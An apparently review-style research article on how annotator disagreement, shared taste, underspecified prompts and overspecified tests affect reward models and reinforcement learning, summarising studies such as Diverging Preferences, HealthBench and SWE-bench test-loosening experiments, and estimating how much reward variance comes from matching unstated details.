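Suppose rested annotators choose a comforting answer over a plainer one 50% of the time, and annotators worn down by hours of disturbing material choose it 80% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the reward model learns a 65% preference for the comforting answer. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes that estimate more precise. If changes in annotators' states instead shifted their choices independently around a stable preference, the effect would act like ordinary noise and shrink with more data.

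Nobody has shown that this happens in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that public datasets usually lack information about workload, breaks or what a person labelled earlier. They do identify a limit of quality checks based on agreement, which can't detect a bias that affects all annotators alike.

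### What agreement rates can and cannot reveal

An agreement rate limits how accurately any person or model can predict a label without knowing which annotator will give it. If two randomly chosen annotators agree 72% of the time, always predicting the more popular answer would match a random annotator's choice between 72% and 83% of the time. The higher figure applies if every pair is equally contested, and the lower one if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others.

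The agreement rate doesn't show why most annotators prefer the same answer. If every annotator prefers the shorter of two correct sorting functions, the rate is 100%, even though the choice is entirely a matter of taste. A study that looked only for disagreement would miss this preference.

Even when individuals often disagree, the average preference of a group can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability of the estimates was 0.966 when the advertisements had no label and 0.975 when they did. These preferences could reflect both sound judgement and shared taste.

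Annotation guidelines can also give annotators the same preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established styles. This probably raised agreement, but it would also lead annotators to prefer a correct program with more comments to an equally correct one with few. Kraus and Kroll recount an extreme case in which researchers wrote very detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Annotators who followed the rules agreed with each other, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama, which few viewers would have thought was right.

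Annotators also can't express a preference if the answers they choose between don't differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but both candidate answers might be secular. The team sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 models and found that, in 60–80% of cases, none of the four leaned towards traditional values or, on a separate scale, towards economic and physical security. For Community Alignment, they therefore prompted a model to write answers that reflected diverse values. Annotators probably agree less often on these answers than annotators with the same tastes would on an ordinary dataset.

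## Why annotators disagree: studies that code the reasons

To find out why annotators disagree, researchers have to look at individual labels and the answers people split over. The most detailed study found that annotators split over the length and layout of answers more often than over what the prompt meant. Different readings of the prompt played a part in roughly 8% of all pairs in one dataset and 5% in another. Both figures come from small samples, and the researchers inferred the reasons themselves instead of asking the annotators.

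### Which pairs count as diverging

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets whose makers had previously published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each labeled by four annotators who could call a tie or prefer one answer slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The team converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point gap as slight and a larger gap as significant.

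A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had a significant preference. For example, it counts if three people slightly prefer answer A and the fourth significantly prefers B, but not if all four preferences are slight. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, and the HelpSteer2 figure covers pairs originally left out of that dataset because of high disagreement.

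The 39% counts every pair on which at least one of four annotators dissented, so it is higher than the rate at which two annotators would disagree. If each annotator had an 80% chance of picking answer A, two would disagree 32% of the time, but at least one of four would dissent 59% of the time. Strong preferences on both sides were less common. In a test sample of 500 MultiPref pairs, annotators diverged on 178, and in 74 of those each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

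### Ten reasons for disagreeing

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten reasons by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, giving a pair several labels if several reasons seemed to apply.

| Reason | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which of two valid readings to answer | 20% | 22% |
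| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
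| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer that some people missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to just over 160%, so the average pair had about 1.6 labels.

In one HelpSteer2 pair, the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer played the server as a character, introducing itself and describing how robust and scalable it was. The other simulated the database program, displaying a command line and waiting for input. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues labelled the pair as an underspecified task.

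In their example of verbosity, a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer used 356 words to discuss factors such as style and personal preference. The other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both answers reflect the same interpretation of the question.

### From diverging pairs to all pairs

The shares in the table apply only to diverging pairs. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and an underspecified task played a part in about 20% of those, or roughly 8% of the whole dataset. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives about 5%. Verbosity played a part in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

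The four style reasons (verbosity, format, aesthetic taste and complexity) overlap, so their shares can't be added. In MultiPref, at least one of them applied to 38% to 82% of the diverging pairs, or 15% to 32% of the whole dataset. Style reasons were therefore about two to four times as common as differences in reading.

These estimates are rough. All but one of the published shares are even percentages, which suggests they come from the 50 coded pairs in each dataset. If so, the 20% for underspecified tasks in MultiPref represents ten pairs, and the true share could be between about 11% and 33%. That would put the share of the whole dataset between 4% and 13%.

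The 8% figure is also not an estimate of how many prompts are ambiguous, because an ambiguous prompt is counted only if the two answers reflect different readings and the annotators then disagree about them. If both answers had simulated the database, nobody would have noticed that the prompt had a second reading.

It is also hard to separate an underspecified task from a difference in style. The person asking about necklaces didn't say how long an answer they wanted, and the length affected the grade. In a broad sense, that prompt is underspecified too, because adding "in a sentence or two" would have specified the length. Zhang and colleagues use a narrower definition, closer to what "ambiguous" usually means. Under the broader one, underspecification would contribute to at least 38% of the diverging MultiPref pairs instead of 20%.

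### How far to trust the codes

The three coders agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. These kappas count two coders as disagreeing if one chose "verbosity" and the other chose "verbosity and format" for the same pair. With partial credit for overlapping labels, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. The paper doesn't report agreement for each reason separately, so the figure for underspecified tasks could be more or less reliable than the rest.

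A more serious problem is that the scheme has no label for an annotator who was careless or undecided. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a coder can usually attribute a disagreement to verbosity, even if the annotator clicked the wrong button. Some of the disagreement attributed to verbosity is probably noise, especially since people in the small repeat test repeated only about two thirds of their own choices.

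The "errors" category doesn't fill this gap, because it mainly covers mistakes in the answers. So the coding can't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that pure error accounts for under a quarter of disagreements. They acknowledge that errors are hard to distinguish from genuine differences of opinion in practice.

### Reasons in other datasets

Annotators' own explanations would avoid some of this guesswork. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues had annotators justify each choice in a sentence or two, then searched the justifications for keywords. They found that 49.4% contained keywords for correctness, 49.5% for coherence (which includes formatting), and 31.2% for length or detail. For science and technology prompts, the figure for correctness was 62.4%.

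These figures cover all preferences, including those that every annotator shared. Correctness comes up much more often here than errors do among the diverging pairs, as one would expect if annotators mostly agree about which answer is right and disagree about style. But the methods differ too much for a firm comparison. For example, a justification that calls an answer "informative" counts here as mentioning correctness.

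The strongest evidence that missing information causes disagreement comes from medicine. In HealthBench, physicians had tagged prompts for uncertainty in a separate exercise, so the tags didn't depend on whether the graders later disagreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* compares disagreement rates across 8,526 of these cases:

| Type of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
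|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when the prompt left out information, but no more often when medicine itself had no clear answer. If they disagreed on the incomplete prompts only as often as on the others, the total number of disagreements would fall by about 31%. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the whole difference, but the incomplete prompts may also differ in other ways.

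The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, which is consistent with the 31% because the two figures measure different things. Even among prompts with missing information, physicians agreed 72% of the time, so a tag is a poor predictor of whether they will disagree on any single prompt.

Ambiguity can also come from the instructions given to annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules that each safety annotator seems to follow and compares them with the rules behind the reference labels. One annotator misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the model's response. Others marked responses as unsafe for deflecting the request or asking a follow-up question, which the written policy didn't clearly cover. Clearer prompts from users wouldn't have prevented any of these disagreements.

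Annotators sometimes disagree because they have to choose one answer when they would accept more than one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, many about cultural or religious matters. Three people judged each response, and they could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so recording only one winner would leave out other responses that most judges accepted.

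Participants accepted 65% of all the responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The acceptance rate is therefore more informative than the 79% figure, since it suggests that people often consider several responses good enough.

Annotators may also disagree because experts and crowd workers want different things. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts annotated each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other.

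This doesn't show that the groups have different tastes. If every annotator had an 80% chance of picking the same answer, the two groups would still choose opposite winners in about 11% of such pairs. The experts didn't share a standard either, since the two experts judging a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

### What reward models do with a divided opinion

If annotators are evenly split over the necklace answers and a developer uses their votes directly as rewards, the short answer will be favoured half the time, and over many attempts a model would learn little about length. A reward model trained on such votes could reproduce the split by scoring both answers about the same, but Zhang and colleagues found that reward models usually don't.

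They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, either on only the majority label for each pair or on every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability each version gave to the answer it favoured, where 0.5 means no preference.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
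| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, significant on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

In MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. At most three of the four annotators (75%) preferred the same answer in a diverging pair, but the model assigned an average probability of almost 80% to the answer it scored higher. Training on every label made the model less confident about all pairs but didn't help it distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones.

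Zhang and colleagues tested this by treating a small difference in reward as a sign that annotators disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their standard models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. Two larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. A model trained to predict both the average opinion and how widely opinions vary scored 0.615, and it was just as accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. So reward models can learn something about which answers divide people, but they don't learn it from standard training.

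A reward model can turn a divided opinion into a fixed preference and apply it every time it scores the outputs of the model being trained, so individual taste doesn't always act like random error.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended queries and compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models. The scores tracked human ratings less closely when the responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed. Part of this drop is expected, because any correlation weakens when the responses being compared have nearly the same rating.

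Language models used as judges also tend to pick a winner whether or not annotators agree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked one in 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed pairs. Some of these verdicts may be arbitrary, since three other models that Jha tested on MultiPref pairs reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

Judges can also prefer one way of handling ambiguity over another. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score answers to underspecified prompts out of 10. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. In the benchmark WildBench, they found six underspecified prompts to which at least one model had replied with a clarifying question. That reply lost in five of the six cases. By contrast, HelpSteer3 annotators were told generally to prefer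 a response that addresses the ambiguity, but not whether it should ask a question or cover several readings.

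## Experiments that supply or remove the missing information

Researchers who code the reasons for a disagreement afterwards have to guess what caused it. Experiments can test such guesses, because if a missing detail affects the grade, supplying or removing it should change the result. Research teams have done this in four main ways:

| What the researchers change | What they keep the same | What a different result suggests |
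|---|---|---|
| What the grader knows about the user | The query and the answers | Graders were filling the gap in different ways |
| How strict the tests are | The solutions | The tests were rejecting solutions over optional details |
| What the instructions tell the model | The tests or rubric | The model could not infer the missing detail |
| What a predictor knows about the grader | The answers and the grader's choices | Graders have lasting tastes of their own |

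Graders agreed somewhat more often when they had extra context, and many solutions that had failed passed once the tests were loosened. On pairs chosen because they were contested, knowing a grader's earlier choices improved predictions by a few percentage points.

### Telling the grader more

Malaviya and colleagues started with the 1,881 queries that three language models had all marked as needing more context. They wrote this context as follow-up questions with answers. For example, the context for "Is coffee good for you?" could include the user's hypertension. Each query had about nine follow-up questions on average, and GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers to them.

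Graders then compared answers from three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the graders saw the context. In the second, only the graders saw it, so the answers stayed the same. In the third, the models also saw it before answering. For every pair and condition, three people judged the answers to each of 100 queries, which gave 2,700 ratings. Five language models also judged each pair.

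| Models compared | Graders | No context | Graders see context | Graders and models see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
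| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

The second condition is the cleanest test of how context affects graders. Agreement rose by about 3 to 5 points among people and 8 to 11 among model judges. All the gains for model judges were statistically significant, but people's only significant gain was 8.7 points, for Claude and Llama in the third condition.

The gains for people look small partly because the team measured agreement as the share of ratings that match the most common rating for each query. Three people choosing at random between the first answer, the second and a tie would score about 63% if a three-way split counts as one match in three, so agreement without context was not far above chance. The score also changes little when more verdicts become unanimous. A rise of 4.3 points means about 13 more unanimous verdicts per 100 queries if the number of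 three-way splits stays the same.

Context also can't help a grader choose between two answers that suit the user equally well. When the models had seen the context too, the majority of human graders called a tie more often for all three pairs of models, with ties rising from 4% to 20% for Claude and Llama. Malaviya and colleagues found agreement of 77–83% when one answer met more of the user's stated wishes than the other. They present these figures as human ratings, but the accompanying baseline figures are identical to those for the model judges, so the ratings may have come from models instead.

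Some disagreement would remain even with perfect context, because graders have different tastes and make mistakes. In the small repeat test of preference labelling, people made the same choice only about two thirds of the time.

The experiment may also overstate the effect of context. Before choosing, graders who saw the context had to check both answers against every item in it, and this checklist alone could have raised agreement. It could also explain why the share of reasons related to style, tone or length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when graders had context.

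Adding context also reversed some model rankings, but people's rankings reversed only when the answers changed too. Without context, people preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. They still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%, when only the graders saw the context. When the models saw it too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%, which mostly reflects how well each model used the context. So with the answers unchanged, the extra information made people somewhat more consistent without changing which model they preferred overall, although individual verdicts may have changed and cancelled out. Model judges, however, reversed their ranking of these two models even with the answers unchanged.

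### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu ran a similar experiment on code, keeping the solutions fixed and changing the tests. They took the SWE-bench Verified tasks that their two judge models had flagged as overspecified and collected failed patches for these tasks from the top 30 submissions. They kept only patches that broke nothing else in the program, which left 2,186 patches for 108 tasks.

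Claude Opus 5.5 then edited each task's tests, with instructions to loosen only what the task description left open. Aggarwal and Hu accepted an edit only if the unfixed code still failed the new tests, and the original fix and the patches that had passed before still passed them. This produced looser tests for 93 tasks, and the model left the other 15 unchanged. 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) now passed.

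In one task, pylint-4661, the user wants pylint to stop storing data in its current folder and follow a standard that stores it in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a different folder, meant for temporary files. None of the top 30 submissions passed the original test, but all 30 passed the loosened one.

Any test accepts more patches once it is weakened, so the 61% needs a comparison. Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and told the model to loosen one requirement in each, even though the tests were fine. Of 417 failed patches for these tasks, 120 (29%) then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of them. The researchers inspected some of these patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, the loosened tests had accepted patches that fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

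Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong patches too. The 32-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of overspecification, but its margin of error runs from 14 to 50 points. In a second comparison, the model got the same instructions for both groups, didn't see the judges' findings and could decline to edit. It declined all 79 unflagged tasks, so none of their patches passed, while 49% passed on the flagged tasks. This result isn't fully independent of the flagging, because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges that flagged the tasks.

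If every newly accepted patch were correct, the median submission would solve 45 more of the 500 tasks, a gain of nine percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat such gains as upper limits, since a loosened test can also accept incorrect patches. The loosened pylint test, for example, would accept an unsuitable location such as `/tmp/pylint`. If 29% of the patches on flagged tasks passed only because the tests were weaker, the average gain would be about 23 tasks, or nearly five percentage points.

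### Removing details from the instructions

Other experiments keep the tests and change the information given to the model. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues as vague summaries. It compared how often coding agents succeeded with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full issue and could answer questions.

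Every model did worst with only the summary and best with the full issue. Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. When asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

These differences are much larger than ordinary ambiguity would cause. The instructions for the summaries required text too abstract to let a coding agent solve the issue. The full version also included developers' discussions, and the simulated user knew which files needed changing. Removing an error message can make a bug harder to find without creating a second reasonable reading of the request. The experiment therefore measures how much agents need information, but not how much of their reward depends on guessing a grader's choice.

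Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, 2026) removed one or two details at a time from tasks that agents could usually complete or nearly complete. In one example, the original task is to make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, and the shortened version is only to change the colour. The grading stays the same, so an agent that chose green would presumably lose credit.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged across models. The simulated user answered only questions about the missing details.

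| Benchmark | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 91% | 73% | 79% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |

The size of these drops depends on which tasks the team kept. The team ran agents on each shortened task and sorted the tasks by outcome. A task was "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and "benign" if every attempt succeeded. The team then chose a mix of the three, so the average drops don't show how much a typical missing detail matters.

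Divergent tasks are the most relevant to reinforcement learning because they reward some guesses over others. Before choosing its mix, the team had 233 shortened versions of the office tasks: 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become different but valid tasks. About 23% were divergent, although the team had deliberately removed details that seemed important and hard to guess.

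The categories also depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once on 45% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks labelled outcome-critical. A task that gives a weak model no useful signal might reward a stronger one for guessing well.

One agent tested on the office tasks succeeded less often when the team replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" (19.2%) than when it deleted them (29.6%). Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while an obvious gap may prompt them to look for the missing information.

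### Details that matter in research reports

Wen and colleagues tested which details matter most when they are missing from queries for long research reports. They removed technical terms, stated preferences or limits on scope from benchmark queries, gave the shortened queries to three research agents, and graded the reports against the original queries.

Removing scope or technical terms significantly lowered scores in most comparisons. Removing preferences, such as a requested comparison or format, usually had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. Citations stayed about as accurate, which suggests that the agents were answering a somewhat different question rather than inventing more evidence.

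Of these results, the preference result comes closest to testing taste, but it is weak evidence that taste doesn't matter. Only 150 queries across the three benchmarks contained a preference to remove, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The agents may also have guessed some preferences correctly, or the rubrics may have given them little weight. A human grader might give format more weight than these rubrics did.

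The agents rarely noticed that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption lost more points than reports from agents that noticed nothing, possibly because agents noticed only the more serious gaps.

### Why models guess instead of asking

In Ambig-SWE's main comparison, the instructions required agents to ask questions. When asking was optional, agents often did not ask. Given a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague issues. Stronger encouragement reduced this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder did not ask under any of the instructions that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried.

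Failure to recognise ambiguity only partly explains why models rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, some of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When told to answer the questions, the models nearly always did so, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers more than clarifying questions, but they did not test this.

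Missing information can mislead both the model and its grader. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked questions about Indian mutual funds and supplied records with unclear field names. One question was about the net inflow to a category of funds, which is the money entering minus the money leaving. The record had a field called "growth", which held the change in total assets. GPT-4.1 reported that number as the net inflow, so its answer was 2.9 times too high.

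Three models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases when they received one unclear record, and in 7 of 126 when they received every candidate figure with a clear label. The second condition also supplied the correct figure, so clearer labels don't explain the whole improvement. A model judge caught mislabelled figures only when the researchers told it what each field meant. Otherwise, it accepted wrong answers that matched the data.

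### Requirements that nobody stated

A missing instruction does no harm if the model meets the grader's requirements without it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They compiled 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, so the team could compare how often models met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

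When a prompt left out a requirement, three models still met it reliably (at least 98% of the time) in 41.1% of cases. On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower than when the prompt stated the requirement. The models reliably met unstated requirements about format in 70.7% of cases, but those that apply only in certain situations in just 22.9%. For example, they often put a summary at the start without being told to, but were less likely to warn a traveller about the weather.

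If a model starts every response with a summary, a grader's preference for summaries creates no difference in reward between its responses. Yang and colleagues think models learn such common conventions during the later stages of training. A model could therefore satisfy many of the preferences graders share without working out what its current grader wants.

These habits can change when a model is updated. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, although the prompts hadn't changed. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may guess more requirements. The study also checks requirements that at least one of three annotators considered important, so it doesn't show how often real graders would reward meeting them.

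### Predicting one grader's choices

The most direct way to measure how much knowing the grader helps is to predict the grader's choices with and without information about them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) did this with data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

The method gives a language model some of a user's earlier choices and has it propose reasons for them. It keeps the reasoning that led to correct predictions, writes a short description of the user, and adds a few informative examples of the user's choices. The model then predicts which of two new answers the user preferred. The table compares these predictions with the same model's judgments when it has no information about the user.

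| Judge model | Chatbot Arena, user unknown | Chatbot Arena, user known | PRISM, user unknown | PRISM, user known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 61.6% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 57.0% |

Information about the user added 5 to 8 points for the two larger models on Chatbot Arena and 2 to 3 on PRISM. The PRISM gains are more precise, because each Chatbot Arena figure has a margin of error of about four points. The examples seem to matter more than the description. With the 70B model, examples alone did at least as well as the full method on both datasets, while a description alone brought no improvement.

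The scores without user information are low partly because the team kept only queries that seemed suited to personalisation, and then only pairs on which five model judges strongly disagreed. This removed many pairs where shared taste or correctness would have made the choice easy to predict. Knowing the user would probably add less on an ordinary dataset. In a hypothetical dataset where a quarter of pairs were this contested, and knowing the user added five points on those and nothing on the rest, the overall gain would be 1.25 points.

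On the other hand, the method had little data per user, with a median of 7 preference pairs in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in PRISM. A longer history might reveal more. Inconsistent choices also limit prediction accuracy. If someone picks their real favourite only 80% of the time, even perfect knowledge of their taste would predict only 80% of their choices.

A model in training usually has less to go on than these predictors, because it sees the prompt but not the annotator's earlier choices.

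Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, isolated knowledge of the rater more cleanly. They trained one model to predict ratings from the item alone and another to predict them from the item plus information about the rater. Both learned from the same ratings, so both could pick up shared taste. The team measured the value of the extra information as

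I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

X is the item, Y is the rating and R is the information about the rater. H is the model's average prediction error on new raters, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the rating the person chose. If a model gave that rating a probability of 50% without R and 60% with it, the error would fall from 0.69 to 0.51, so the reduction, I, would be 0.18.

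The team tested three kinds of information about the rater: earlier ratings, a written "value profile" that a language model inferred from those ratings, and demographic details. Earlier ratings helped most, and the best profiles kept more than 70% of the ratings' predictive value. Demographic details added little except in a survey of political opinions.

These results come mainly from four large datasets on political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, where people's values probably matter more than in a typical chat comparison. The study also included chat preferences from PRISM, but with only about 8,000 ratings the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

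Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups with similar profiles. Two groups kept 60% of the usable information about raters in the toxicity data and 51% in the political survey, and eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Groups worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements. Where raters fall into a few types, a model would need to identify only the grader's type, which is easier than learning one person's tastes.

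## Estimating the share of reward variance that comes from matching taste

No published study seems to measure directly how much of the difference in reward between answers comes from taste and how much from correctness. The figures below are new estimates based on published measurements and two simple models, one for tests and one for preferences. For coding tasks graded by tests, roughly 3–12% of the reward variance comes from unstated details if a model gets half its answers right, and 14–40% if it gets nine in ten right. For ordinary chat prompts graded by a reward model, perhaps 40–70% of the variance isn't explained by human ratings of correctness.

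### Why only differences within a prompt count

Group-relative training compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so points that a grader gives to all of them have no effect.

Much of the variance in reward scores is between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models select training data, scored the answers in HelpSteer2 with six reward models. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in scores was between prompts, while almost none of the variance in human ratings of the same answers was. An estimate based on all the variance would therefore count many differences that can't affect training.

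The advantage formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small preferences. Suppose all eight answers to a coding prompt pass the tests and earn 1, and a reward model adds a style bonus that runs from 0 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01. The answer with the 0.07 bonus gets an advantage of about +1.53, nearly as much as the +1.73 that a passing answer gets when six of the eight fail.

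According to *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a paper on training models not to give in to users' pressure, groups with similar scores produce advantages near zero and contribute little. But its formula divides by the spread of the scores in each group, so this is true only when the scores are identical. Once every answer to a prompt is correct, even a faint preference can determine the whole update, unless the developer skips the division or ignores very small differences.

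### Tests that check an unstated detail

A test has no taste in the usual sense, but a detail that it enforces without stating has a similar effect, because it separates answers that are all correct. Let c be the probability that an answer is correct, and m the probability that a correct answer matches the unstated detail. An answer earns 1 if it does both and 0 otherwise, so it passes with probability cm, and the variance of its reward is

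cm(1 − cm)

To find the part due to matching, compare answers that are equally correct. Wrong answers all earn 0, so their rewards don't vary. Correct answers pass with probability m, so their rewards have a variance of m(1 − m). Since correct answers make up a share c of the total, matching contributes cm(1 − m). Dividing this by the total variance gives

share due to matching = (1 − m) / (1 − cm)

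If a model guesses the detail half the time, matching accounts for 67% of the variance when c is 0.5 and 91% when c is 0.9. The share approaches 100% as c approaches 1, because nothing else then separates the answers.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula for a closely related case in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*. They train models to answer questions about images, and an answer earns reward only if it is correct and follows the required format. They want to know how much of the reward variance reflects correctness among answers with the same format, so the two factors swap roles. Their proof also covers correlated factors, as long as m is the matching rate among correct answers, as defined here.

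These percentages apply to tasks that have an overspecified test. In a pool where a fraction f of tasks do, and the rest accept every correct answer, the share is

f·cm(1 − m) / [f·cm(1 − cm) + (1 − f)·c(1 − c)]

Aggarwal and Hu provide values for f and m. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified as overspecified, and the top submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. If the two groups are otherwise equally difficult, m is 31/88, or about 0.35. The table shows results for Verified and two other collections, using the same m for all three.

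| Overspecified tasks in the pool | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, as in SWE-Gym (unstated text or values) | 8% | 12% | 30% |
| 23%, as in SWE-bench Verified | 12% | 18% | 40% |
| 35%, as in SWE-Bench Pro | 19% | 28% | 53% |

For the same tasks, the share of reward variance that comes from matching taste depends heavily on how good the model is. When the model fails half the time, most of the variance comes from ordinary mistakes on the clear tasks. When it is correct 90% of the time, those tasks produce little variance, but about two thirds of correct answers to the overspecified tasks are still rejected.

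Two technical choices affect these numbers. The first is to attribute to matching all the variance that comes from correctness and matching acting together. This fits the definition of taste as a preference among correct answers, but attributing that variance to correctness would also be reasonable. For Verified, that would lower the 12% to 6% and the 40% to 36%.

Second, the table gives more weight to prompts with more variance, whereas dividing by the standard deviation gives equal weight to every group with mixed results. With groups of eight, the Verified figures become about 13% and 31%. The second figure falls because, when 90% of attempts at a clear task are correct, 57% of groups still contain at least one failure, and each of those groups counts as much as a group from an overspecified task.

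### Harder tasks and fixed habits

The value of 0.35 for m could be too low if the flagged tasks are harder, since some of the failures would then be real mistakes. Aggarwal and Hu's results can be broken down by how long engineers expected each fix to take:

| Expected time | Flagged tasks solved | Other tasks solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 41% | 93% | 0.44 |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 32% | 85% | 0.38 |
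| Over an hour | 16% | 68% | 0.24 |

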